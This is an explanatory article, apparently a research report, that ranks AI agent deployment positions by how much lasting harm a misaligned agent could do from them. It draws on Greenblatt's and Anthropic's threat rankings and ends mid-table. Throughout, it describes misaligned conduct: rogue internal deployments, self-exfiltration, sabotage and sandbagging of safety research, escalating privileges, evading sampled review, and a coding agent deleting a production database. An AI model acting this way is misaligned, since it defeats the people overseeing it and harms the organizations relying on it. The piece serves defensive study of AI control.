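# Which deployment positions would give a misaligned AI agent the most leverage

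## Misaligned agents, positions and leverage

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. Companies and governments now use agents in AI research, software development, cybersecurity, infrastructure and defence. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The damage a misaligned agent could do depends heavily on its job, because the job determines which systems and data it can access and which decisions it can influence.

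An agent uses tools to act on other software directly, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to decide what to do with. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the usual parts of an agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agent works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

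Definitions differ on how independent a system must be to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, sets a low bar. The system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a general description of the task, without step-by-step instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most agents are not fully autonomous. It also separates autonomy (how far an agent acts without its user) from capability (how well it performs on tests). A very capable agent may have less autonomy than a mediocre one if it has to stop for approval before every change and the other can run unattended. Autonomy depends as much on the job as on the model, because whoever deploys the agent decides much of how independently it works.

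An AI agent can be misaligned without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, developers or users give a model a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of them correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a workplace example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots.

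### One model, different jobs

A deployment position is a job that an organization gives to an agent, together with the systems, data and decisions the agent can reach. The idea builds on work by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who define a deployment context as a use case within a specific environment. In their example, a military uses one AI system only to scan and transliterate archival documents and another inside a targeting system. Only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction has worse consequences but is no more likely.

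Two further terms describe what an agent can do within its job. An affordance is a resource or tool in the agent's surroundings through which it can affect the world, such as an email account. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a certain way. To publish posts on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both a connection to the site and permission to publish, but it may only have permission to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources, and so has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

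Leverage is how much lasting harm an agent could do from its position if it were misaligned, given the checks on it. "Lasting" excludes damage that people notice quickly and undo easily. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, and they do not treat easily contained events as loss of control. The definition includes checks because sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Two agents with identical access can therefore differ in leverage if a person inspects everything one of them does and nobody monitors the other.

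### Likelihood, capability and reach

How likely an agent is to be misaligned, how capable it is, and what its position lets it reach are separate questions, though arguments about dangerous agents often conflate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for a severe loss of control, an AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also separates what systems can do to undermine control from how often, and why, they do it.

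Ranking positions by leverage means comparing how much harm a misaligned agent of a given ability could do in each one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the probability *p* that someone deploys a misaligned system from the expected harm *H* if someone does. The overall expected harm is *p* × *H*. Leverage affects only *H*, so a position with very high leverage can still carry a small overall risk if *p* is tiny.

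Reach is worth studying separately from capabilities for practical reasons. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Capabilities also change quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents as reliably failing on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by September the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An organization can list the tools and permissions it has granted without settling these questions about capabilities.

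Affordances and ability are not fully separate, though, because affordances affect how much of its ability a model can use, and ability affects what it can reach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If they do, an agent's granted permissions are only a lower bound on its reach. Stix and colleagues also expect economic pressure to bring more capable systems broader access and more sensitive work, which would put the strongest models in the positions with the most leverage.

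### The six positions

The comparison covers six kinds of work:

- AI research automation: agents write code for experiments, run them and analyse the results to help develop new AI models.
- Monitoring of other agents: an agent examines what other agents are doing and flags or blocks actions that look unsafe.
- Code review and software delivery: agents check proposed changes to software and help move approved changes into the versions people use.
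- Security monitoring: agents watch computers and networks for signs of intrusion and look for weaknesses that need fixing.
- Infrastructure operations: agents keep computing systems, or services such as electricity, running by adjusting settings, installing updates and responding to faults.
- Government or military support: agents help officials and armed forces with analysis, planning and administration.

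Some such deployments already exist. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, although people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI that helps write, evaluate and debug code, and lists using some AI systems to oversee others among the safety methods under development. In government, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites deployments on the US military's classified networks and press reports that the National Security Agency uses AI models to scan for exploitable vulnerabilities. Practice already exceeds the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks but observes that they increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

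The six positions overlap. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are the environments that Stix and colleagues single out as high-stakes. Code review, security monitoring and the monitoring of other agents take place in all of those environments, and in ordinary companies too. An agent that reviews code for a power company holds two of the six positions at once, and its leverage depends on both the review and the power company. A position's leverage therefore depends on several features, only some of which are clear from a job title.

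### Misalignment, hijacking and honest mistakes

An agent can also do harm because an outsider has taken it over. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a website or database, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model.

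Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a system misaligned if it takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend, and mistaken if it causes harm without realizing it. By that test, the agent that ran to the coin's old location probably made a mistake, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as a case of misalignment. A workable test is whether the agent failed at what it was trying to do or succeeded at the wrong thing. An agent that misreads a file name and edits the wrong file has made a mistake, while the one that disables security updates to protect its uptime figures is misaligned because it did what it set out to do. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart from a single action, and the American agencies' definition of a control incident does not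 require anyone to do so.

Researchers disagree about how much AI mistakes matter as a source of severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such malfunctions in advance. Even if researchers solved alignment, they argue, an ordinary malfunction could still set off a loss of control once AI systems had enough access. This argument is theoretical, but it suggests that the risk from mistakes depends more on how much access people grant AI systems and how well they test them than on the systems' goals.

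In all three cases, the harm an agent can do depends on its access. An outsider who hijacks an agent gains its access, a mistaken agent errs with whatever access it has, and a misaligned agent uses its access for its own ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write, "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". The US government has long taken the same approach to insiders, meaning people with authorized access to an organization's systems or information. Pistillo and colleagues quote the government's definition of insider threat, which covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and argue that it fits AI models as well. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage whatever the cause.

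A ranking made for misalignment still applies only partly to hijacking and mistakes. The danger of hijacking also depends on how much outside material an agent reads. Mistakes serve no goal and are not concealed, while a misaligned agent might hide what it has done. Routine testing can therefore be a good check for errors but a poor one for misalignment.

### The evidence for a ranking

Five kinds of evidence bear on which positions have the most leverage. The most direct is published risk rankings, in which researchers and AI companies say where they think a misaligned system would do the most damage. These are expert judgements, often about events that have not happened. Stix and colleagues, for example, put critical infrastructure and the military on their high-stakes list after finding two concrete scenarios for each in the literature. They added AI research largely because companies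 and researchers were paying it more attention. Rankings may agree because the researchers and companies behind them have read the same scenarios.

Cases of human insiders provide evidence of actual damage, which the rankings lack. Pistillo and colleagues list insiders such as an FBI official with access to counterintelligence files and a network engineer with administrative control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network. Such cases can show what a given kind of access makes possible and how long its abuse can last. They are weaker evidence about motives. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human personnel, because many copies of an agent can run at once and an agent has no career or liberty to lose.

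Studies of infrastructure that other systems depend on address the size of the harm. They trace how a failure in one system cascades to others that rely on it. Their results hold whether the first failure came from a storm, a faulty update or an agent, but they cannot show whether an agent would start a cascade. Evidence is also more limited where the connected systems are themselves agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but found little empirical evidence from deployed systems.

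In controlled experiments, researchers can give an AI model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does and whether the checks catch it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This grade reflects the quality and direction of the findings, not a probability. No study had high external validity, which would give good grounds to expect the same results in real deployments. They add that responsible research may never be able to reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind today's. Much of this work also concerns how likely models are to misbehave and how capable they are, so the most useful experiments for ranking positions are those that keep the model the same and change the job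 or the checks.

Reports on deployed agents describe either the access that agents hold or incidents involving them. Descriptions of access are the firmest evidence of the five because they require no assumption about how an agent would behave. Incident reports, such as the two from July 2026 that *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites from the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI, show what agents have done outside planned experiments. Uuk and colleagues caution that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident or trace it to its cause. Incident reports are therefore bound to be incomplete, and a position with few of them may be poorly monitored rather than safe.

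## What makes one position more powerful than another

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a framework for judging how much damage an AI system could do in a particular deployment. The framework covers the deployment context, the affordances the system has there and its permissions to use them. Stix and colleagues call these factors extrinsic because they belong to the system's surroundings. They leave aside two intrinsic factors, capabilities (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use).

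Stix and colleagues accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but one is impractical for now because researchers disagree about dangerous capabilities. For example, they disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself before autonomous replication became a danger. Companies also measure similar abilities differently. Anthropic set its first threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work at the company, while Google DeepMind's threshold depended on how much AI had already accelerated AI progress. Several capabilities might also be more dangerous together than separately, which thresholds for single capabilities usually ignore.

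The framework therefore cannot predict which models will misbehave. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) attempts that prediction by treating loss of control as emerging only when a misaligned motive, a capability to cause harm and evasion of monitoring occur together. Measures designed with this second framework lowered failure rates, but it was validated in contained simulations, so its accuracy in real deployments is still uncertain. The two frameworks are compatible because the first addresses the size of the harm and the second its probability.

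### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues describe two features of a high-stakes context: a malfunction would have severe effects, and the environment is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that a failure could spread before anyone stopped it. Their list of such contexts draws on infrastructure scenarios involving large-scale power cuts and failures across several critical sectors, and on military scenarios involving AI systems that coordinate forces. The list includes AI research partly because of concerns that AI systems working on AI could set off explosive growth in capabilities. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

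The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses almost the same three factors, under the names criticality, access and permissions. Its examples of critical environments include energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms.

Stix and colleagues recommend that once an organization has chosen a context, it check whether the task needs each affordance, consider everything the affordance would make possible, and use permissions to rule out what the task does not need. This applies the principle of least privilege to an AI system. Their example is an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant does not need internet access to answer messages. Nor does it need permission to delete them, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and lets the user recover them. The user can approve each email before the assistant sends it, and can let it see when the calendar is free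 without showing it appointment details.

These restrictions can also make an assistant less useful. If it sees only the current email thread, it cannot leak the rest of the inbox, but it also cannot use earlier messages to write a better reply. Stix and colleagues leave this trade-off to the deployer. They advise reviewing it regularly and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one or the inbox starts to receive more confidential messages.

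### Severity and persistence

The *Playbook* also grades the possible outcomes by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system's further actions and the harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a line of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence does not include how hard the damage is to repair, so an event could be easy to interrupt and still leave permanent damage.

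They use the two axes to define three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. One coding agent, for example, deleted a company's production database although its instructions were to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

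The boundary between the first two degrees is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion threshold that a US government risk assessment used in 2011 for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

These categories come from a review of 130 works for passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of the scenarios met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Eight of those were in the bounded category, four in the strict category and none in deviation.

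Twelve hypothetical events are a weak basis for a scale, and they are not independent, because half come from two publications. One of these, by Kalra and Boudreaux, is the source of both infrastructure scenarios and one of the two military scenarios behind the list of high-stakes contexts. The absence of deviations is also unsurprising, because people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe an event as minor as a deleted database.

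The measurements are weaker still. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as the proxy for both severity and persistence, so their graph could not have shown an event that was severe but brief, or mild but hard to stop. About half of the estimates are their own rough calculations. For a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, they scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States and got $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. All four extinction scenarios have the same estimate, $543.5 trillion. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact and that economic cost may not be the best proxy. The eight-to-four split shows which outcomes researchers have described concretely but is no evidence of how likely each one is. Severity and persistence are still useful concepts for comparing positions.

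### Concentrated and diffuse harm

Two positions that allow equally severe harm may need different safeguards if an agent could cause the harm with one action in the first but would need thousands in the second. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly distinguishes immediate harms, such as a leak of private information, from gradual ones, such as the loss of human skills.

*Prioritizing threats for AI control*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ranks the dangers that misaligned AI could pose. Greenblatt separates concentrated harm, which takes only a few actions, from diffuse harm, which requires an AI system to behave badly many times. An agent could do concentrated harm by disabling the monitoring of other agents, or diffuse harm by doing slightly worse safety research than it could, day after day.

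For concentrated harm, Greenblatt recommends blocking suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them. The reviewers have to be fast, because every blocked action holds up legitimate work, and they have to pick out the few actions that matter most. For diffuse harm, reviewers can usually let the work continue and examine it later. Greenblatt allows for exceptions, such as a single critical piece of work that a few bad actions could ruin, or military operations too fast for delayed review.

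*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) points out that reviewing a sample of actions offers little protection if an AI system needs only a few actions to succeed. Suppose reviewers check a random 10% of an agent's actions and recognize every harmful one they see. They have a 90% chance of missing a single harmful action. If the harm takes 50 such actions, the chance of missing them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Spot checks work better against harm spread over many actions only if each action looks wrong on its own. A reviewer might see nothing suspicious in any one piece of slightly poor research.

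A reader's comment on Greenblatt's article adds that an action with catastrophic consequences does not always need an immediate check. A bad batch of training data could make the next generation of models misaligned, but developers would have time to find the problem before they trained on it. The number of actions needed to cause harm is therefore separate from the time available to stop it. Blocking review is most valuable where a few actions are enough to cause harm and their effects begin at once.

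The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an earlier mathematical version of some of these ideas in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only a system's average behaviour over a long period is important. If any one decision can lose at most *ρ* in value, and *k* decisions pass before developers can retrain the system on what it has done, the possible damage before correction is about *ρk*. Christiano wants the system's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision would then shrink over time. He assumes that developers can judge decisions correctly. He can prove the bound only for a simple class of learning problems, but gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

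The quantity *ρk* can also serve as a rough guide to leverage, if *k* is the number of actions an agent takes before anyone can step in. An agent that can lose at most $10 per action and takes 1,000 actions between reviews can lose at most $10,000 before someone stops it. More frequent reviews reduce *k*, which helps against diffuse harm. They help much less when *ρ* is so large that a single action can do serious harm. An organization then has to restrict that action or require approval for it.

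For reviews to shorten *k*, the reviewers must also be able to recognize a problem. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, conditions could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

### Motives and options

Permissions and reviews limit what an agent can do, regardless of what it wants. Carlsmith calls this option control and contrasts it with motivation control, which means shaping what an AI system wants.

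Carlsmith illustrates the roles of motives and options with an employee who is considering stealing from her company by breaking into its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live on the run. Her decision depends partly on her motives: how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. It also depends on her options, including the chance of success, the size of the gain and what she would have to do to get it. Societies try to influence both by making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

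An AI system's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and its deployment position is the part of that environment that an organization controls most directly. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI alignment focus too much on two extremes: trusting an AI system with any amount of power, or being safe against the worst possible motives. Giving the system a position with less leverage is a more modest protection that reduces the harm bad motives could cause and may also make misbehaviour less attractive to an agent with mixed motives.

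### Five criteria for comparing positions

Together, these ideas suggest five criteria:

- Reach: the systems, data and decisions that the agent can affect, including other systems that depend on them.
- Permission to act: whether the agent may only read, may propose changes or may apply them.
- Reversibility: how completely people could undo the effects, and at what cost.
- Time to discovery: how long harm could continue before someone noticed it.
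- Independent checks: whether someone or something outside the agent's influence examines its actions, and whether this happens before or after they take effect.

Reach combines context and affordances. Reversibility includes repairing damage, which persistence leaves out. Time to discovery is separate from both, because people cannot undo a change they do not know about. For example, a fault in a rarely used backup might take a minute to fix but go unnoticed until someone needs the backup.

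Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* cites Anthropic figures in which only 0.8% of the agent actions studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That average is reassuring about agents in general, but it is a poor guide to any one position, because a job may consist largely of irreversible actions.

A check is independent only if the agent cannot control or influence it. Carlsmith is especially wary of using one untrusted AI system to oversee another, because the overseer might approve bad actions. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check than it appears, even in a separate role, because both copies might be misaligned in the same way.

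The five criteria affect one another, so they do not add up to a score. Broad reach matters less if an agent can only read, and a missing check matters less if people quickly notice mistakes and can undo them. Leverage is highest where all five are unfavourable.

### One model with three sets of permissions

Suppose a company that sells business software can use the same AI model for three jobs. In the first, the model reads customers' support tickets and summarizes them for staff. In the second, it proposes changes to the software, and an engineer approves or rejects each one. In the third, it applies changes directly to the version that customers use.

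| Criterion | Reads tickets | Proposes changes | Applies changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Customers' messages, and decisions that staff base on the summaries | The software and its users, but only through the engineer | The software and its users |
| Permission to act | Read and summarize | Propose | Apply |
| Reversibility | Easy for a poor summary, impossible for private information that has leaked | Complete before approval; afterwards, it depends on the change | Depends on the change |
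| Time to discovery | Possibly long, if nobody compares summaries with tickets | Before release if the engineer spots the problem; otherwise as long as for a direct change | After the change takes effect |
| Independent checks | Staff who read the original tickets | An engineer, before each change | Automated tests and later reviews, if the company has them |

The model is equally capable and equally likely to be misaligned in all three jobs, but its leverage differs greatly. The second job mainly extends the model's reach, from messages to the software itself. The third extends its reach very little further but removes the need for the engineer's approval. A list of the systems each agent touches would therefore make the last two jobs look almost identical.

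The first job gives the agent the least leverage overall, but it is not the safest on every criterion. Staff might act on misleading summaries for months, while an attentive engineer could catch a bad change the same day. Read-only access can also be harmful if the tickets contain confidential information and the agent can send it elsewhere.

How much safer the second job is than the third depends on how carefully the engineer reviews each change. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Annotation is much simpler than reviewing software, so the size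 of the effect may not carry over, but careful review also takes extra effort. If the engineer routinely approves changes without reading them, the agent has nearly as much leverage as one that applies changes itself.

The company could also choose something between the second and third jobs. It might let the agent make minor, easily reversed changes, such as corrections to help pages, and require approval for everything else. Stix and colleagues use the same approach when they let the email assistant archive messages but not delete them.

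### Agents that widen their own access

A capable agent might not stay within the access it started with. If the ticket-reading agent could obtain the engineer's permissions, the differences between the three jobs would matter much less. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access, or might get around restrictions in ways nobody has foreseen. They call the resulting danger a "state of vulnerability", a term that covers both systems that already have enough access to cause a loss of control and systems that could acquire it.

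The starting position still affects how hard this would be. An agent that already has permission to apply changes needs no further step to misuse it. One that can only read has to gain that permission first, and the attempt could fail or attract attention. Carlsmith's account of the employee explains why these obstacles matter even if each can be overcome. They lower the chance of success and raise the chance of getting caught, which can make the attempt not worthwhile. Carlsmith argues that, for the same reason, restricting an AI system's options can be useful even if it doesn't completely succeed.

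Positions also differ in how easily an agent could use them to gain more access. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An agent that only summarizes tickets has no such tools. A comparison of positions' reach should therefore include the ability to grant or obtain further access. Organizations can limit this ability. In the email example, Stix and colleagues advise considering whether the assistant should be able to request extra permissions at all, because users may agree without thinking through the consequences.

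The objection becomes stronger as AI systems become more capable. Carlsmith expects restrictions on options to work best with systems that are not yet superintelligent, meaning not yet vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system might use strategies that people could not anticipate or recognize, and if it had many easy routes to power, its original position would hardly matter. A ranking of positions is therefore most informative about agents that can overcome some restrictions but not most of them, and it will need revising as agents become able to overcome more.

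## How control researchers and AI companies rank the dangers

AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards around them. Researchers in this field decide which dangers to guard against first, and AI companies make similar judgements when they assess their own models. Both usually rank harmful outcomes, such as a model stealing a copy of itself, without specifying which positions could lead to them. But each outcome requires a certain kind of access, so the rankings are also evidence about which positions would give a misaligned AI the most leverage.

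### Greenblatt's priorities

Greenblatt's ranking, in the article that separates concentrated from diffuse harm, covers threats that could plausibly add to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. From most to least urgent, they are:

1. Rogue internal deployments, in which copies of a model run on the developer's own computers without its knowledge or monitoring.
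2. Sabotage of important work that people can check at least partly, especially safety research.
3. Other security failures, including self-exfiltration, in which a model steals a copy of itself and runs it on outside computers.
4. Substantial manipulation of people.
5. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on tests of a model's capabilities.
6. Sabotage of work that is much harder to check, such as strategic advice.
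7. Very large side effects, such as terrorism or attacks on other organizations' computers.

These rankings show priorities for prevention, so a low rank does not always mean the harm would be small. Greenblatt puts terrorism last because even basic monitoring would probably catch it. Some positions may lack that monitoring, and an agent in one of them could still do enormous damage through terrorism.

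### Why rogue internal deployments come first

In Greenblatt's worst case, rogue copies of a model secretly use a large share of an AI company's computing power, perhaps a quarter, and can alter anything else that runs on the company's computers. The model would have "de facto control over the core operations of the AI company". It could do its own research, make better plans for gaining power, ruin the company's safety research, and weaken safeguards that developers believed were working. A rogue internal deployment would therefore make several other dangers on the list easier to bring about. Greenblatt considers a deployment this severe, if undetected, nearly as bad as a problem could be.

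Greenblatt calls the feasibility of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and would like security experts to study it. He thinks a deployment this large could most plausibly go unnoticed once AI systems do most AI research by themselves, because people would then know much less about what their computers were doing. AI systems might also work too quickly and coordinate too well for people checking the records to keep up. The model would need roughly the skills required to automate AI research. Smaller versions are also possible, in which the model has less computing power or cannot interfere with other work.

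The case for ranking this position first depends on how bad the outcome would be at a stage of automation that companies have not fully reached. There is no record of similar events to test it against.

The positions closest to a rogue deployment are inside AI companies. An agent that operates a company's computing systems or runs experiments on them already has some of the access required. An agent that monitors other agents could affect whether anyone noticed the deployment. An agent that summarizes research papers for the same company would first have to gain much broader access.

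### Why sabotage comes before theft

Greenblatt ranks sabotage second because it could defeat a particular plan for making advanced AI safe. Under this plan, developers do safety research with AI systems they do not fully trust, then hand the work over to somewhat more capable systems that are aligned. Sabotage could leave those successors misaligned or poorly secured. Greenblatt worries about this more than about sabotage that would help AI systems seize power directly, for example by weakening a country's armed forces.

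The plan also determines the order within this category. Safety research that is fairly easy to check comes first, followed by other checkable software work, including security improvements. Greenblatt places security work slightly lower because a shortage of labour limits it less. Partly checkable work outside software, such as defences against biological weapons and potentially research on conventional weapons, comes next. For weapons research, preventing sabotage matters more to Greenblatt than getting useful results.

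Greenblatt ranks conceptual research and strategic advice much lower because they are hard to check and the plan can probably succeed without much help from AI on them. That is a sensible way to allocate limited effort but a poor guide to leverage. If an organization does rely on an agent's strategic advice, a misaligned agent has more time to do harm because the advice is hard to check. A ranking by leverage would therefore place such work higher.

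Self-exfiltration comes third because the stolen copy would probably have much less computing power than a rogue internal deployment and would lose any privileged access to the company's systems. Other developers with similar models and more computers could overtake it. Greenblatt still considers theft dangerous, since a stolen model might ally itself with a government that had ample computing power but could not steal the model on its own. Theft would matter less if the developer had already published the model or many others had already stolen it.

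### How willingness to slow down changes the order

Greenblatt's ranking assumes a developer that can put substantial effort into safety and would, for instance, pause development for six months to reduce the risk of misalignment. For a developer less willing to slow down, preventing sabotage moves ahead of preventing rogue internal deployments, because the developer might be unable to prevent such deployments at all. If a pause of more than five years seems likely, preventing theft might move ahead of obtaining useful work.

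The second change arises because a stolen model could make a long pause impossible to maintain. The stolen copy could continue to act or improve elsewhere while the developer waited. A company that never intended to pause would lose less from the same theft.

Only one of these changes affects leverage. An agent with access to stored models has more leverage at a company that plans a long pause, since it could ruin the pause as well as steal the model. At a company in a hurry, rogue internal deployments drop to second place because they are hard to prevent, though they would do no less harm. If anything, an agent there has more leverage because prevention is weaker.

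### Anthropic's pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic publishes assessments of how its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025), found a very low but not fully negligible risk from the models then in use. For that pilot, Anthropic (2025) divided the danger into nine pathways by which a model's actions could lead to catastrophe. One was leaks, which require a job with access to confidential information and some way to pass it on.

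The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight pathways, with no separate one for leaks. Anthropic's April report on its Claude Mythos Preview model lists six, plus a heading for any others. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) returns to the eight from February, with slightly different titles. The number of pathways is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger grew or shrank.

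Anthropic does not assign the pathways to particular jobs. The second column below infers a position from the access that each one would require.

| Pathway in February and August 2026 | Position it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly worse than the model could, across many tasks | AI research automation |
| Interfering with particular pieces of safety research | AI research automation, especially testing and analysis |
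| Hiding weaknesses in code that could help later misaligned models | Code review and software delivery at an AI company |
| Corrupting the data used to train later models | AI research automation, especially preparing data |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Infrastructure operations or security monitoring, with access to stored models |
| A lasting rogue internal deployment | Infrastructure operations or AI research automation, with control of computing power |
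| Interfering with research at other well-resourced AI developers | AI research automation at a customer's company |
| Interfering with decisions in major governments | Government or military support |

AI research automation appears in five of the eight rows, but that count shouldn't be used to measure danger, because it depends partly on how finely each risk is divided. Anthropic lists four pathways for sabotage of its own research and software, but only one for all interference with governments. If it had listed military and civilian decisions separately, government work would appear twice without being any more dangerous.

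Anthropic's pathways also leave out power grids and hospitals, although Stix and colleagues list critical infrastructure among their high-stakes contexts. The omission follows from Anthropic's February threat model, in which an AI system uses its access within an organization to manipulate that organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. A long power cut could kill many people without making a future catastrophe more likely. The list is therefore strong evidence of which positions worry an AI company most, but it does little to show that an agent running a power grid would lack leverage.

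In February, Anthropic concentrated on versions of the threat that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly 50% or more in relative terms (from 2% to 3%, for example). A 50% increase would add half as much expected harm as already existed, which is why Anthropic considers sabotage nearly as serious as the catastrophes it could help bring about.

The same report comes closest to judging jobs when it compares two ways of using AI. Anthropic would consider a severe impact very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would consider a severe impact "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do, though this would also depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. The comparison supports giving agents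 less freedom in important jobs, but it does not show how much oversight alone would help, because the models in the first case are also less capable.

### How Anthropic assessed the risk in August 2026

The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic's strongest model for this work was therefore available only in positions inside the company, where several of the pathways begin.

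Anthropic also changed the threat model between the two reports, so their ratings do not measure exactly the same thing. The February report included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations and referred to future catastrophic outcomes. The August report excludes honest mistakes, as thezvi points out, but refers more broadly to "significantly harmful outcomes".

Anthropic separates misalignment into kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind, Anthropic calculates risk in principle as

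risk = *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose there were a 1% chance of misalignment that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards prevented four-fifths of it. The risk would be 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2, or 2 units. Anthropic does not put numbers into the formula. Its judgements are verbal:

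| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*P*) | Harm if it occurs (*H*) | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed examples | Low | Likely |
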